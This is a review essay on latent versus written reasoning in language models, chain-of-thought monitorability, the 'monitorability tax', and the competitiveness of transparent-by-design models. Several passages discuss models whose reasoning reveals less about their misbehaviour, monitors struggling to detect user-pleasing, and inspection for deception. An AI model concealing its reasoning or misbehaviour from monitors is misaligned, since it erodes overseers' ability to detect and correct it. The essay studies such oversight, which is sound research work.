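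On the connected-points task, a model reasoning in text reached 100% accuracy after learning from the steps of an explicit algorithm. The written solutions for ProsQA showed only the correct path, so text may have done badly there partly because the model never learned to write out a search. If so, readable reasoning on such tasks requires longer text but doesn't reduce accuracy. The results for arithmetic expressions also show that text isn't always better for arithmetic. Separate brackets can be worked out at the same time, while the steps of a word problem often have to be done in order.

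### Did Coconut's vectors do the searching?

The last two rows of the Coconut table suggest that the vectors contributed little on ProsQA. A model that went through the same training stages without them scored 95.5%, so most of the gain over written steps came from the stages. But on word problems, the vectors raised accuracy from 21.6% to 34.1%.

To test this directly, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (*The Illusion of Superposition?*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 and three other models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, then removed the vectors at test time. Accuracy on ProsQA fell by at most one point. The final answer was already the leading candidate before the first vector, so the models had apparently learned to find it in a single pass.

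Small models trained from scratch on a simplified version did use their vectors to hold several candidates. Without the vectors, a two-layer model's score fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. Width mattered more than depth, as the theory would suggest. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with 2 layers and 768 dimensions scored 96.0%, while one with 12 layers and 320 dimensions scored 72.4%. But the simplified task has a vocabulary of only 40 tokens, so the wide models easily had room to give each token its own direction.

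Training may explain why the fine-tuned models didn't search. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) describes a version of Coconut that reuses data from earlier stages and trains the model to predict only the next step, so the model sees the final answer less often. Adding noise to this model's vectors severely reduced its accuracy on ProsQA, which indicates that it depended on them.

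Pretraining on text also seems to favour reasoning in text. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues examined a method that gives a model a weighted mixture of possible next tokens instead of one token. In a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, replacing a mixture with its most likely token hardly changed the model's internal activity. The mixtures already had nearly all their weight on one token, and pretrained models learn to settle on one token in their last layers. Some of text's success may therefore come from how developers train models rather than from how well text suits the tasks.

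### Larger models and current practice

Latent reasoning has since improved on mathematics. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Butt and colleagues that trains continuous reasoning with reinforcement learning and performs about as well as reasoning in text on established mathematics benchmarks.

On programming, written reasoning and reasoning inside the network's layers seem to work best together. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) tests a looped model, which passes its input through the same layers twice. The loop alone brought only single-digit gains, and written reasoning did not improve the model without a loop. Fine-tuning the looped model to write out its reasoning raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, by 26.9 points.

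OpenAI may already use a similar combination. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that an anonymous source told *The Information* that OpenAI's Astra model is a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this but said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If he is right, long chains of dependent steps still have to pass through text, though each written step can cover more work. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card, which says that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

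Readable reasoning remains part of OpenAI's safety strategy, but the company expects it to become less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models can do more without written steps when their pretraining loss is lower, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond monitoring written reasoning. The constraint may therefore weaken as models improve, even if developers never replace words with vectors.

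### The monitorability tax

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures part of the cost of keeping reasoning legible. It uses monitorability as a proxy for transparency, defined as how well a second model can predict properties of the first model's behaviour, such as whether it used a hint. The researchers trained models whose pretraining compute varied about 100-fold, gave them all the same reinforcement learning tasks, and tested each with different amounts of reasoning.

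A small model that reasoned at length could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of the work without writing it down. The small model needed more compute, however. With the same compute, the large model could have reasoned for longer and performed slightly better, but it would have been much harder to monitor. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for what is given up by choosing the small model.

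The company trained each model only once and tested performance on mathematics, science and programming, the same subjects it used for reinforcement learning. It did not count the extra time needed for longer reasoning. Every model in the comparison reasoned in text, so the tax measures the performance lost by moving more of the work into words. It doesn't show how much a model would gain from reasoning in vectors.

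### What the text leaves out

Readable text can also fail to show how a model reached its answer, because the model may do some of its reasoning internally. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) notes that written reasoning often improves answers without reliably explaining them, and that its role varies greatly between tasks.

Placeholder tokens, for example, contain no reasoning but give the model more positions at which to compute. In the Coconut experiments, adding them raised accuracy on word problems from 21.6% to 24.1%. Hao and colleagues also cite work in which filler such as rows of dots helped with highly parallelizable problems. Requiring readable reasoning lowers performance most on those same problems, so the text may also be least informative there. A long chain of dependent steps is harder to hide, because the model can't fit it into one pass.

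In OpenAI's tests, monitors that read a model's reasoning did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only its actions and answers, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. But monitorability was very low on one test of whether a model was trying to please the user.

Training may make the reasoning text more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for how much information it gives about the model's output. This stage helped monitors in all three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained to shorten its reasoning. However, text that predicts an answer well may still omit much of the computation that produced the answer.

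## Can transparent models compete?

Developers adopted written reasoning because it made their models better, and readability came with it. Most structural transparency constraints lower performance, which has led to a simple argument that developers won't use them:

1. When developers compete, they don't adopt safer methods that lower performance.
2. Making a model transparent by design lowers its performance.
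3. So developers won't make their models transparent by design.

How well the argument holds depends on who is buying the model, what they want it to do, and how much of it the constraint covers.

### The alignment tax

Researchers call what developers give up to make an AI system safer the alignment tax. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the term to Paul Christiano's 2019 talk *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), in which he credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The entry *alignment tax* on the forum LessWrong describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to a maximum tax, where aligning a system makes it useless. Christiano proposes persuading developers to accept the tax and finding methods that reduce it.

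In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, describes three kinds of cost: lost performance, development costs and delays in releasing a model. The performance cost of a transparency constraint is the first kind. Guide Labs also had development costs, since it labelled billions of passages with concepts.

Leike measures lost performance as a tax, the extra compute a model needs at run time to make up for the loss. If the model has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it has to write four answers, but only on a tenth of its tasks, the tax averages 30%. (Leike's post puts this at 40%, which counts all four answers instead of the three extra ones.) For a customer who has only those tasks, the tax is 300%.

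Leike thinks even a 10% alignment tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch between models. For example, OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and the two rivals became more widely used, though Leike acknowledges that the products also differed in other ways. The tax can also be negative. People preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

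*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system can do the work people want from advanced AI. If a transparent model needs more compute to match an opaque one, that mostly threatens training competitiveness, since a developer can recover the lost performance by adding compute. A concept bottleneck that discards information the answer requires threatens performance competitiveness, because more compute can't restore that information.

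### Does transparency have to lower performance?

Guide Labs argues that transparency barely reduces performance. The company objects to treating ordinary training "as if training were a law of nature", and reports a small, fixed offset for its concept layer. By contrast, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues think their weight-sparse networks are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, so nobody will be able to train a frontier model this way. One co-author later called the 100- to 1,000-fold figure for the efficiency gap "quite pessimistic", because the team had concentrated on making the method work at all, and expects the gap to shrink a lot but not to close.

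That comment appeared under a forum post, *why not just train for interpretability*, which argues that designers can't guess the right structure for a network, just as someone who draws a map of New York without looking at the city can't fix it by adjusting the drawing. The post's example is the random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree is readable in principle, but the forests were hard to read and performed poorly by today's standards.

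The co-author replied that crude assumptions have already helped. Sparse autoencoders rely only on the assumption that few features are active at once, but their features seem closer to natural concepts than individual units do. Also requiring sparse connections made the circuits even simpler.

Another commenter argued that a constraint lowers performance only if it stops the network from finding the real structure of the data, and that building in the right structure should make a model both more readable and more capable. A third commenter had trained a language model on DNA, whose two strands carry the same information in complementary letters and opposite directions. Models built to treat both strands alike trained far more quickly than unconstrained ones. But the unconstrained models learned many features that didn't depend on the strand, which the constrained models never seemed to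 learn. This is one person's account, but it suggests that a constraint can suit the task and speed up training without making the features easier to find.

*Interpretability isn't Free* argues the opposite. Training already pushes a network to get as much as possible from every unit, so limiting each unit to one meaning should lower performance at a fixed network size. A reply suggested that modules with clear interfaces might help training escape poor solutions. Earlier experiments support each view under different conditions. The toy models of superposition lost a lot of performance when features were rare and outnumbered the dimensions, while networks with correctly assigned modules usually outperformed ordinary ones.

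### The tasks that decide adoption

A single figure for the performance loss can mislead buyers, who care about the loss on their own tasks. Steerling-8B's average gap of about 10%, for example, combines very different test results. Guide Labs' results put it 1% above the mean of the six models in the comparison on school mathematics, but 4% below it on school science, 21% below on academic subjects and 53% below on competition mathematics. These gaps don't isolate the effect of the concept layer, but the 53% gap would matter most to a customer who needs advanced mathematics. The comparison also leaves out programming, on which Steerling-8B scored poorly.

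Another safety method trains a model to imitate a person who can consult the model. Hubinger expects it to be competitive at general decision-making but not at fine motor control. That would be good enough if most of the valuable work is intellectual.

Whether transparent models can compete may depend largely on programming, research mathematics and long tasks that an agent carries out by itself. The direct evidence on programming comes from small tasks, where weight-sparse circuits were easier to explain for closing quotation marks than for tracking a variable's type. For larger tasks, the likely loss in performance has to be inferred from the structure of the work. Code has little randomness to mask a model's errors. Programmers also divide software into functions that exchange little information, so writing one function may be a nearly separable task. Finding a bug that depends on how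 several functions interact is less separable. A transparency constraint might therefore do little harm to routine programming and much more to debugging a large program.

Neither Guide Labs nor Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tested their models on research mathematics or long agent tasks, so the inference is weaker for these tasks. Checking one line of a proof is fairly separable, because it usually requires only a few earlier lines and a known rule. Finding a proof requires searching through many possible steps and knowing many rarely used results. Superposition and pruning experiments suggest that rare features and stored facts are among the first things a constrained network loses. A fixed list of concepts would also be limiting, because mathematicians often need concepts that nobody has named yet. The closest experiment is Sheng and Fu's work on short formal proofs, which are very different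 from research mathematics.

In long agent tasks, as in long written answers, small faults have many chances to cause failure. If a constraint raised the chance of a fatal mistake from 0.1% to 0.2% per step, the success rate on a thousand-step task would fall from 37% to 14%. An agent that tests its work and recovers from mistakes would do better. Agents also pass much of their information from step to step as notes, commands and files, which people can read without any constraint on the network.

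### The delay behind opaque models

A compute multiplier can be converted into time. Suppose a transparent model needs M times as much compute as an equally capable opaque one, and the compute available for training grows by a factor of g each year. The transparent model arrives t years later, where g^t = M, so

t = ln M / ln g.

If compute grows fourfold a year, a multiplier of 2 means a delay of half a year, a multiplier of 100 means 3.3 years, and a multiplier of 1,000 means 5 years. Recent growth has been slightly faster. *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year. The table gives the delay in years at each rate.

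| Compute multiplier | 2.5-fold growth | Fourfold growth | Fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 4.3 |

The delay persists after the transparent model catches up with today's opaque ones, because the opaque ones will have improved by then. It can be compared directly with the lead in Hubinger's definition. If compute grows fivefold a year, a compute multiplier of about 2.2 would use up a six-month lead, and a multiplier of 5 would use up a one-year lead. A concept layer that raised loss by 1% would require 18% more compute, which means a delay of about five weeks. Weight sparsity currently requires so much extra compute that it would use up any realistic lead.

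The estimate assumes that the growth rate stays constant. Epoch AI finds that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If nothing replaced that source of growth, fivefold annual growth would slow to about 3.6-fold, and the delay for a multiplier of 100 would rise from 2.9 to 3.6 years. The leading companies have also expanded faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Epoch AI notes that once they hold a much larger share of that supply, their growth will depend more on total production. The column for 2.5-fold growth gives a rough idea of the delay in that case, although that rate describes new chips, not all chips in use.

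Better training methods would shorten the delay if transparent models benefited from them equally. For example, if these methods doubled the effectiveness of each unit of compute every year, fivefold growth in compute would be equivalent to tenfold growth, and a multiplier of 100 would mean a delay of two years. The formula also assumes that the multiplier stays the same as models grow and that developers of transparent models can get as much compute as their rivals.

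Running costs are harder to overcome. Weight-sparse transformers need the extra compute for every answer, and Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar improves by only 49% a year. At that rate, a model that is 100 times as expensive to run would take about 11.5 years to match today's price for an opaque one through cheaper chips alone. Opaque models would get cheaper at the same rate, so the hundredfold price difference would remain.

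### Avoiding the full cost

Some uses of transparent models don't require them to match the best opaque ones. In a forum summary of the weight-sparse work, Leo Gao says the main aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. If a sparse equivalent needed 1,000 times as many, training it would be expensive but possible, at about 3 × 10^26 operations, or 60% of what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which it lists as the largest known training run. Readability is the greater obstacle, because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found no reliable rule for most nonzero weights even in much smaller sparse models.

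The co-author who commented on the forum thought a readable model 100 times behind the frontier would still be very valuable for developing a theory of intelligence. Another commenter hoped it would also show how to train better models with less compute. The co-author doubted this because ordinary research would probably improve efficiency far more for the same effort.

Leike makes a similar allowance for AI systems that do alignment research, since they don't have to win customers. If the research would normally cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax raises that to only 11%. Multiplying the research cost by 100 would make it equal to the cost of the model, and multiplying it by 1,000 would make it ten times as high. Leike thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable, depending on how much research is necessary.

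A second option is to use transparent models only in narrow domains. Rudin's case for readable models on tabular data is the best-known example. The person who trained the DNA model wanted a tool for biologists and considered it useful even though it was only partly readable. Its designer expected one unit for each of two well-known DNA patterns. The model instead had groups of units that each responded to a single position in a pattern, which a list of named concepts written in advance would have missed.

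Developers could also keep an opaque model for customers and study it through a second, more interpretable model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this on a small scale by linking a sparse model to a dense one and translating activity between them. During training, they ran mixtures of the two networks and penalized differences from the dense model's predictions. Customers would lose no performance, because the dense model would still produce every answer. The developer would have to pay for the sparse model, but could spend less by having it cover only a narrow set of situations, such as those in which a model might deceive someone.

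The experiments used models with only four layers. The readable network also isn't on the path from input to output, so the pairing fails Gao, Meng and colleagues' test of causal necessity, and the readable network's explanations are only as accurate as the translation.

Constraining selected layers does keep the readable part on that path. Guide Labs estimates that its concept module would make up less than 1% of a frontier model if the list of concepts stayed the same length. Of the ways to add some transparency to a general model, this probably adds the least overhead. A reader would see which concepts influenced the final step, but very little of how the earlier layers arrived at them.

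### Would anyone pay for transparency?

Leike's warning about competitive markets applies when nobody enforces common standards. If every developer had to meet the same transparency requirement, none would lose customers to a less transparent rival, though customers would still get weaker models.

There is little evidence of actual demand for transparent models. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) points to audits, certification, insurance and procurement as emerging reasons to want verifiable evidence about a model's internal workings, but this is a forecast of demand rather than a record of sales. According to notes on *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opaque models can't be used in parts of finance and healthcare where the law requires explanations. Such laws favour transparent design only if regulators reject explanations added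 after training, because a bank that can satisfy its regulator with an approximate explanation has little reason to replace its model.

Customers don't always choose a transparent model, even when it appears to be as accurate as an opaque one. US courts use COMPAS, although Rudin reports that three readable rules predict re-arrest just as well. This is possibly because a company can sell a secret formula more easily than three rules that anyone can copy.

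Safety checks could create a different kind of demand for transparent models. Hubinger points out that if developers have to inspect a model for signs of deception during training, a method may be uncompetitive because its models are too opaque to pass. Developers then couldn't finish training the opaque models that a transparent model would otherwise compete with.
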